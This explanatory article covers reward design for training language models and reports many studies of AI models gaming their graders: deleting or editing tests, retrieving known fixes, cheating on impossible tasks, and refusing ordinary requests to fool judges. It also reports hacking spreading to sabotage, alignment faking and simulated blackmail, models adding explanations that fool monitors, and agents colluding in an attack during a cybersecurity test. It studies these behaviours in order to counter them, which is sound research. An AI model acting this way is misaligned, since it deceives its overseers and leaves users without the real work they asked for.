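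The evidence that correct rewards teach something is stronger where researchers have controlled for these effects. Wen and colleagues used the 2025 AIME, and Wang and colleagues invented algebraic systems that no model could have seen. Zhu and Kang compared their results with those from rewarding format alone. Gupta and Joshi recommend running comparisons with random rewards and format rewards, testing more than one model family, and using problems newer than the model. Models can also memorize answers to programming benchmarks. According to Cursor, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory.

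### What tests and proof checkers leave out

Code can work and pass a project's tests but still be code that the maintainers would refuse. In *Research Update* (2025), the evaluation group METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing solutions that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. Common faults were missing tests and documentation, formatting errors and code that was hard to maintain. Because there were so few tasks, the 38% has a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

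In a larger comparison from March 2026, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder. METR (2026) concluded that the maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents tested dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Unlike human contributors, the tested agents also had no chance to respond to comments. METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on agents' ability.

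When tests like these set the reward in RLVR, a tidy solution and a messy one that both pass get the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the tidy one. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the unit tests, but some make better design trade-offs. Cursor, which rewards coding style as well as correctness, adds further rewards when it notices a bad habit. For example, its model at one point began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments. Other developers score such qualities with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a second model applies.

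Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects were written to confirm one particular change, so a different solution that is just as good may fail them.

The weak point in formal proofs is the statement, which may not match the intended problem. If a translation accidentally includes the assumption that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, every conclusion follows, and the checker correctly accepts a one-line proof. Subtraction can also cause a mismatch, since 3 − 5 equals 0 for Lean's natural numbers.

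An audit of five benchmarks for Lean, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, lists 4,833 possible defects, 398 of them confirmed by machine proof. Some statements were trivially true and others impossible to prove. In training, an impossible statement only wastes compute, because every attempt fails. A trivial one can do harm if the model exploits the flaw in some attempts and is rewarded for it. People can carefully read the formal statement of an important theorem, but they can hardly do the same for 100,000 training tasks. One system translates answers into formal statements before proving them, yet about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

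### Guessing and stated confidence

A pass-or-fail score also gives no credit for admitting doubt. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know", even when the guess has a 1% chance of being right.

When the reward scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, GRPO trains the model not to say so. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, the model says it doesn't know in 12, guesses wrong in three and guesses right in one. The correct guess gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 attempts each get −0.26, so training discourages admitting ignorance just as much as guessing wrong.

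A developer can subtract a penalty c for wrong answers. Guessing then has an expected reward of p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer incurs a penalty. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is at least 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only if it is at least 90% sure. But on a problem the model solves 2% of the time, even a penalty of 1 gives an attempt an average reward of −0.96. The model would learn to decline such problems and could no longer learn from its rare successes.

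Rewarding well-judged confidence avoids this. The model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right, and the reward is

r − (q − r)²

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest when q equals p, the true chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, and 0.20 if it claims to be certain. With honest reporting, the average reward is p², so the model still gains by getting more answers right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The models' stated confidence matched their accuracy much better than after ordinary RLVR, with no loss of accuracy.

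The verifier's errors affect this reward too, because the model can only learn how often the verifier accepts its answers. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of right ones, the model would learn to report 85% confidence in an answer that is certainly right and 5% in one that is certainly wrong.

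## Models that exploit the grader

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as by deleting a failing test. A model can repeat an exploit like this, unlike a random error in the verifier. If deleting the test earns a reward once, it will probably earn one again, so training makes the behavior more common.

Suppose a model uses an exploit in 1% of its attempts, and the exploit always scores. The other 99% are honest attempts, which score 20% of the time. Of 1,000 attempts, 10 earn a reward through the exploit and 198 through honest work, so the exploit makes up 1% of all attempts but 4.8% of the rewarded ones. The table assumes that each round of training doubles the odds of the exploit and leaves the success rate of honest attempts at 20%.

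| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the exploit | Average score | Honest successes, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 15% |
| 7 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 10 | 91% | 93% | 2% |
| 15 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The developer sees the score climb to almost 100% while the model gradually stops doing the task. More of the same training won't fix this. After 15 rounds, all 16 attempts are rewarded in about 96% of groups, so those groups give GRPO no training signal.

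Exploits have the biggest advantage on hard tasks. In the example, the exploit earns 80 points more than honest work, but it would earn only 10 points more on a task that honest attempts solve 90% of the time. Consistent with this, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models hacked less when the training included easier problems. Developers can't rely much on adding easy problems, because a model has little left to learn from them.

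### How exploits get into training

Training can only reinforce an exploit that the model tries at least once. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the puzzle or the checker. Six of eight models trained directly with RLVR never learned to cheat.

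The researchers then fine-tuned those six models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. After RLVR, two of the models cheated on over 96% of the final test problems, though Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. As cheating spread, some models abandoned correct solutions they had found earlier. Developers often fine-tune on attempts that passed the tests, and this experiment shows how doing so can teach a model an exploit that later training makes more common.

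A similar problem occurred in a much more realistic run. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to add features to existing software. Some agents found a finished copy of the feature in leftover files, as Cursor's model had done. They did so in 12.3% of attempts at these tasks but in 42.8% of rewarded attempts. If every attempt that found a copy was rewarded, the other attempts succeeded about 19% of the time, close to the figure in the invented example. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks after identifying them.

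### How often models cheat

Measured rates of cheating range from under 1% of attempts to all of them, and depend at least as much on the task as on the model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, but the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

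METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time, so the model didn't simply misunderstand what people wanted.

It can be hard to say whether a clever shortcut counts as cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. They told models to follow the description, so any solution that passed had to involve cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on short programming problems. Models couldn't pass these tasks honestly, and the rates of cheating in ordinary use are probably much lower.

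Newer models still cheat. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating.

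In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to break the rules of its cybersecurity tests, which allow models to attack only certain targets. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, so questioning models and reading their reasoning aren't enough to catch it.

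It's unclear whether the problem is getting better. The people Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026 still named resistance to hacking as the most important quality of a training task, even though models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it cheats. Rogero lists three comparisons. More capable models generally cheated more in two of them, though each had one developer's models as an exception, and cheated less in the third.

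These findings can all be true. A model may cheat less on last year's tasks and still cheat often on this year's harder ones, and a more capable model can find exploits that an earlier one would have missed. AISI thinks the details of training matter as well as ability.

### Higher scores with lower ability

Reward hacking wastes compute on attempts that teach the model the wrong thing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares coding models trained with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the published fix for a bug. The table gives averages across three benchmarks of real software problems.

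| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no detected hack | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected hack | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would choose the first model, although it solved far fewer problems without cheating. The comparison somewhat exaggerates that model's weakness, since it might have been able to solve some of the problems it hacked. But late in the run without the monitor, the rate of clean solutions also fell sharply while the test score could stay high, so performance itself got worse, in addition to being measured wrongly.

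Hacking also inflates the scores of finished models. According to Rogero, Cursor used a second model in June 2026 to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. METR found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider its results a robust measure of the model's abilities. A developer who uses such scores to choose between training methods may pick the one that makes models better at cheating.

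### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. The best-known evidence comes from a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, which Rogero summarises and *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) partly replicates. Anthropic's researchers described possible hacks to models, in their instructions or in synthetic documents, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on production coding environments where those hacks could work.

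Once the models had learned to exploit the grader, they also cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and sabotaged safety research. Some pretended to go along with their training while holding other aims. The training rewarded passing coding tests and was not meant to produce any of this behavior. Further training on human preferences removed it from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

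Changing the instructions during training worked better. In "inoculation prompting", the developer tells the model that hacking is acceptable in this environment. The models still hacked, but hacking no longer led to other misconduct. One explanation is that a model learned in earlier training to associate cheating with bad intentions, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens both. If the instructions allow the hack, using it is no longer disobedient. Rogero notes that researchers don't yet understand well why the method works.

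Jose and Stastny tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. They then measured misconduct in simulated situations, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Five models that had learned to hack scored 0.25 to 0.36 for misconduct. Models trained with the permissive instructions scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

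The researchers also tried to change the model's attitude beforehand, with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, but after learning to hack it scored 0.37 to 0.55, worse than without the documents. Its stated views were therefore a poor guide to how later training would affect it.

Both studies gave the models hints, so they show what learning to hack can lead to, but not how often models learn it in ordinary training. Another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The method also doesn't stop the hacking and can speed it up, so the developer still loses the honest work that the training was supposed to improve.

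It's harder to trace misconduct in a commercial model back to its training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

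This looks like the behaviour of models that had earned rewards by exploiting graders. But it happened in a test, and METR's investigation didn't cover earlier incidents from training, so it doesn't prove that training caused the behaviour. Rogero, citing a presentation by OpenAI, says that models had exploited an internal system for over two months and that OpenAI continued training them after fixing the flaws. Establishing a cause would require comparing versions of the model from before and after the suspect training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed investigating whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

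### Closing the loopholes

The most direct defence is to block the exploit. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but models also solved fewer of the original problems because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored that performance, though models could still cheat by writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

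Zhong and colleagues also changed what they told the models. The next table shows how often models cheated on tasks whose tests contradicted themselves.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
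| Option to stop and ask for a human, software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. METR had also found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task. This may be because METR's instructions only ruled out cheating, while those of Zhong and colleagues also told the model to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests. In training, though, stopping must score at least as well as cheating, or the model will learn to ignore the option.

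An isolated grader protects against tampering. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the grader rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and runs it under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. For tasks about speed, it checks correctness and running time on different inputs, so a program can't store the answers during the first check and return them during the second. The developers also attacked their own graders with fake solutions to find flaws in advance. In *One to More, More to One* (2026), the grader similarly takes only the agent's code changes and tests them in an environment the agent never touched.

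Isolation doesn't help if the agent can find the fix in a later version of the public project that the task came from. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes such a leak in the official files of SWE-bench, and the model's developers cleaned their own training tasks the same way the benchmark's files were cleaned. The Qwen team also cleaned its tasks, but according to its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), late in training the model found new ways to download the original project. The team couldn't cut off the internet, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it blocked commands that combined a link to a code repository with a download tool, and in a manual check afterward, the hacking had practically disappeared.

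Blocking an exploit also stops training from reinforcing it. In *The Verification Horizon*, attempts that tampered with the test system in a hardened environment passed only 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. But attempts that retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time. Retrieval occurred in only 4.3% of attempts, but it is the exploit that further training would make more common. The comparison isn't exact, since a model may tamper mainly when it's already stuck.

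### Penalties for detected hacks

A developer can also have a monitor look for hacks and take away the reward. Suppose the monitor catches a share d of the exploits and subtracts a penalty c for each one it catches. Leaving aside false alarms, an exploit that would otherwise always score earns on average

(1 − d) − c · d

Honest work in the first example earns 0.2, so the exploit stops paying when

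d > 0.8 / (1 + c)

The monitor has to catch more than 80% of the exploits if it only cancels the reward, or more than 40% if it imposes a penalty of 1. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, monitors based on language models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42–65% on software projects.

Several monitors can catch more hacks than one, provided they miss different hacks. Two monitors that each catch 60% of hacks would together catch 84% if their errors were independent, but only 60% if they missed the same ones. METR once searched a set of runs both by looking for suspiciously high scores and by having a model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two hacks, the model found two others, and the score search found one that the model had missed.

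The calculation also treats all exploits alike, but the monitor may never catch some kinds, and training then favours those. In the first example, an exploit takes about seven rounds to grow from 1% to half of all attempts. One that starts a hundred times rarer, at 0.01%, takes about 13 rounds, only about twice as long.

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They penalised hacks detected by either a larger model or a small program that read the trained model's internal activity. Most of the ten runs with each kind of monitor still ended in hacking. The hacks also changed to suit the monitor. When the larger model was the monitor, 29% of hacks had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in training without a monitor. These explanations made the larger model less likely to flag the hacks.

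For comparison, they simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than the real ones, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. Random mistakes have no pattern that a model could learn to exploit. So a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work as part of the reward. In some setups in two other environments, better-designed monitors reduced hacking to the level seen before training.

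The Qwen team's much better results may be partly due to how it updated its monitor. It repeatedly sampled new attempts, had another model look for unfamiliar tricks, and added the recurring ones to the list of behaviour to penalise. But the team also used this monitor to judge which solutions were clean in the final comparison, so any hack it missed would have counted as clean. A check by people or by an unrelated monitor would make the result more convincing.

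METR warns that penalizing models for reward hacking may teach them to hide it, and suggests using a monitor to find flaws in the grader and then fixing them. This avoids rewarding a model for fooling the monitor, but someone has to repair the grader each time a flaw is found. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for reward hacking.

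## Training on work that no program can check

A program can check a sum or the contents of a database, but much professional work has no equivalent test. Many different condolence letters can be good, so there is no single right answer to compare a letter with. An investment plan or a medical treatment may take years to show results, which is too long to wait during training. Experts may disagree about whether a legal argument is sound. Finding a mistake in a long contract can take as much work as writing the contract.

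One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on work that is valuable and quantifiable, which describes many routine office tasks, such as updating customer records. For work that is hard to quantify, developers need either a different source of reward or a training method that doesn't require scoring, such as supervised fine-tuning. Another interviewee thought supervised fine-tuning was more practical when good examples are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to get.

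### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into criteria, and a second model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each one. In the basic version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward is

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. The table applies these weights to three invented answers to a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin and wants to add ibuprofen.

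| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of a higher risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions paracetamol as an alternative | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids telling the patient to stop the warfarin | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Answer B gives dangerous advice but scores higher than C, which is safe but unhelpful. C would score higher only if the weight of the last criterion were above 1.3. Gunjal and colleagues found such fixed weights brittle. They got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10.

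They had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually from a reference answer. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on medical conversations and tested it on 1,000 other conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge with neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9% |
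| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric alone raised the result by about eight points over the plain judge, and giving it a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by twelve. However, the small model GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the paper's main evaluation, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

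Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a similar Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three leading models from different companies check its verdicts. Early in the medical run, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

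With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, implied a claim without stating it, or was merely on the right topic.

A better judge can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. When the three leading models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained one on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

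Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. With these weights, a model can raise its score by writing longer answers with more claims, and the number of wrong claims rose with the length. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, so the cause isn't certain.

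*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same version twice. This makes the rubric harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

### Judges that compare answers or reason first

A judge can also work without a list of criteria, either by scoring one answer at a time or by comparing two. With comparisons, an answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. An answer that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or 0.71. Comparing two answers is often easier than choosing a number, but a group of eight has 28 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges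 in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* and found that training with comparisons took about six times as long.

One study trained small Qwen3 models to imitate the verdicts of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on general requests, then used them as judges in GRPO. Some of the judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds agreed with the large model about equally well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a judge with 14 billion weights and a rubric but no reasoning scored 90, and a reasoning judge with 8 billion weights scored 89.

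Models trained with the non-reasoning judges got almost full marks from them, but their scores from the large model eventually fell. Models trained with the reasoning judges got higher scores from the large model too. But when the researchers read the answers of a Llama model trained this way, they found that it had learned to deceive judges by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that made the refusals look correct. Warning the large model about this in its instructions didn't help.

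The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this eight-billion-weight Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Yin and colleagues also used a model judge when they found large gains on Arena-Hard after training on conversation, so someone would have to read their model's answers to rule out the same problem.

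Judges that check an answer against a reference can fail in even simpler ways. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which the "answer" was only a punctuation mark or a phrase that typically begins a piece of reasoning. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of these and GPT-4o accepted 15%. In one training run with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs ended up being just an opening phrase of this kind. Using several judges helps less than one might expect because they make many of the same errors. By one estimate, nine leading models are equivalent to about two independent votes, which is a reason for some caution about the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used.

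### DeepSeekMath-V2

The best evidence that a model judge can support training on difficult tasks comes from *DeepSeekMath-V2*, by Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek. They wanted a model to write full mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Such proofs have no final answer to compare with a known one, and bad reasoning can still reach a correct conclusion.

They began with the grader. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally wrong). The grader learned by reinforcement learning to list the faults in a proof and then score it, with a reward of

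1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

But this rewards only the score, so a grader can earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an untrained verifier that correctly rejected the answer 54 to a counting problem whose answer is 48, but concluded in its explanation that 54 was right.

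DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check the grader. It rates whether the faults the grader lists are real and whether they justify the score. The grader's reward is multiplied by this rating, so an invented fault can reduce the reward to zero. With this check added to training, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained just as accurate. The checking model itself measured that quality, so the figure is weaker evidence than an expert's assessment would be.

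The grader then supplied the reward for the model that writes the proofs. The writer also had to assess its own proof, and its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − grader's score|) × quality of the self-assessment

The table shows the highest reward possible in each case.

| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
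| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The proof-writing model gets a higher reward when it reports a fault in its proof than when it leaves the fault out, and the highest reward when it fixes the fault. Before this training, the model tended to label its proofs correct even when the grader easily found mistakes.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find. This is a general problem for graders that have no reference answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, such a grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. DeepSeek responded to the problem by retraining its grader on new proofs. To label them, it had the grader analyse each proof many times and used the second model to confirm any faults. If the second model confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no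 analysis found a real fault, the proof got a 1, and unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds, and DeepSeek reports that in spot checks the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores can't be the result of the model fooling its own grader. But the model used a very large search. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on single attempts is less convincing because DeepSeek's own grader scored it.

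It is an open question whether the approach works outside mathematics. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a similar check on the grader in training a Nemotron model, but again for olympiad problems. The closest comparison for general requests is the judges of Liu and colleagues. They also reasoned before scoring, but their reinforcement learning rewarded only the verdict and its format, and the researchers didn't retrain them as the writer changed. Those two differences might explain why one project got valid proofs and the other got deception, though nobody has tested this.

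Mathematics also has an advantage that no training method can supply, which is that mathematicians can usually confirm a gap in a proof once somebody points it out. This gives any check on the grader a firm basis. The same may be true of an accounting error or a security flaw. It's much less true of a weak opening paragraph, because two good editors may disagree about whether it is weak.

### The probability of a reference answer

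Many subjects have good written answers to use as references, but no program that can recognise other good answers. A developer can let the model reason, then measure the probability it assigns to the reference answer. If the reasoning raises that probability from 10% to 90%, it was presumably useful. This method needs no judge, and the model doesn't have to write its own answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) uses this probability directly as the reward.

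The probability reward works for short answers. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained a Llama model with three billion weights on the MATH problems. The model's score rose from 17% to 44% with the probability reward and to 43% with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

If the reward is the probability of the whole answer, it is close to zero for long answers, because the probabilities of all the tokens are multiplied together. If the model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.80, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.82 makes the answer over 100 times as probable, but the reward is still practically zero. Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward avoids this problem, because the logarithm rises from −44.6 to −39.7.

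When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a model on long proofs, it learned nothing when the reward was the probability it gave to the reference proof. Using the logarithm of that probability improved its predictions of the reference proofs, but only as much as supervised fine-tuning did. The model also almost stopped reasoning, going from 474 tokens before the answer to 9. Measures that kept the reasoning long made the results worse.

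*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that a related method eventually outperformed supervised fine-tuning on long proofs. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, that run was about ten times as long. The evaluation measured only how well the model predicted the reference proofs and did not grade any proofs the model wrote. A reference shows one good way to do the work, and a model can get better at predicting it without getting better at the work.

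### Agreement and confidence

When there is no reference answer either, a developer can use the model's own answers to set the reward. The model attempts a question several times, and every attempt that gives the most common answer earns a reward. This assumes that a model is more often right when its attempts agree.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that each round of this kind of training raises the odds of the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer in 45% of attempts and the right one in 35%. If each round doubles the odds of the wrong answer, after five rounds the model gives it in 96% of attempts and the right one in about 2%. The training can make a model answer consistently, but it cannot correct a confident mistake.

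In their experiments, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights at first improved as fast as one trained with the correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers tried many settings for five such rewards, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. The most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. A confidence reward that multiplied the token probabilities led to very short answers, and those that averaged confidence over tokens led to repetition. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a similar failure in a run that rewarded responses for being probable. The responses' average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

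Training on no more than 128 problems avoided the collapse. In one set of 32 problems, almost all the majority answers were wrong, but training on them still improved the model's performance on other problems. As with the random rewards that Shao, Li and colleagues tested, the gain can't have come from correct information in the reward, so training probably brought out something the model could already do. These methods may therefore be useful for briefly adjusting a model to a particular set of questions. They need answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and reports.

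The ceiling might be higher for stronger models. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from ordinary RLVR. But the probabilities a model assigns to different answers at the start still set the limit. He, Zuo and colleagues got better results when the model checked its own solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, where checking is much easier than solving. A version of the same small model that follows instructions better improved its score from just over 60% to more than 80%. That advantage disappears when work is as hard to check as it is to do.

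### Rewards from live users

Cursor can get rewards from the people who use its coding agent. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company deploys a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs its usual tests for regressions and releases the new version, completing the cycle in about five hours. A simulated environment can copy a computer fairly well but not a user, and training on live use avoids having to simulate one.

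In a comparison between groups of users, Composer 1.5's code stayed in the project 2.28% more often after this training. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. The faster responses may also account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

The model also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately making one on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts those calls as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward didn't discourage asking too much, and the share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the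 formula. Penalising wrong answers creates a similar problem, because a model can score best by not answering.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make exploits easier to notice, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. That holds for faults that users can see, but a security hole may stay in a project for years and count as a success all that time. The method also needs many users who react quickly. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as tasks get longer. A developer of medical software could hardly release a new version every five hours and wait to see whether patients got worse.

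### How much professional work these methods can reach

Gunjal and colleagues treat ordinary RLVR as a rubric with one criterion that a program can check. On this view, rubrics extend the method to any subject in which experts can say what a good answer needs. The opposing view is that a judge with a rubric is still a kind of learned reward model, and that a model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its mistakes.

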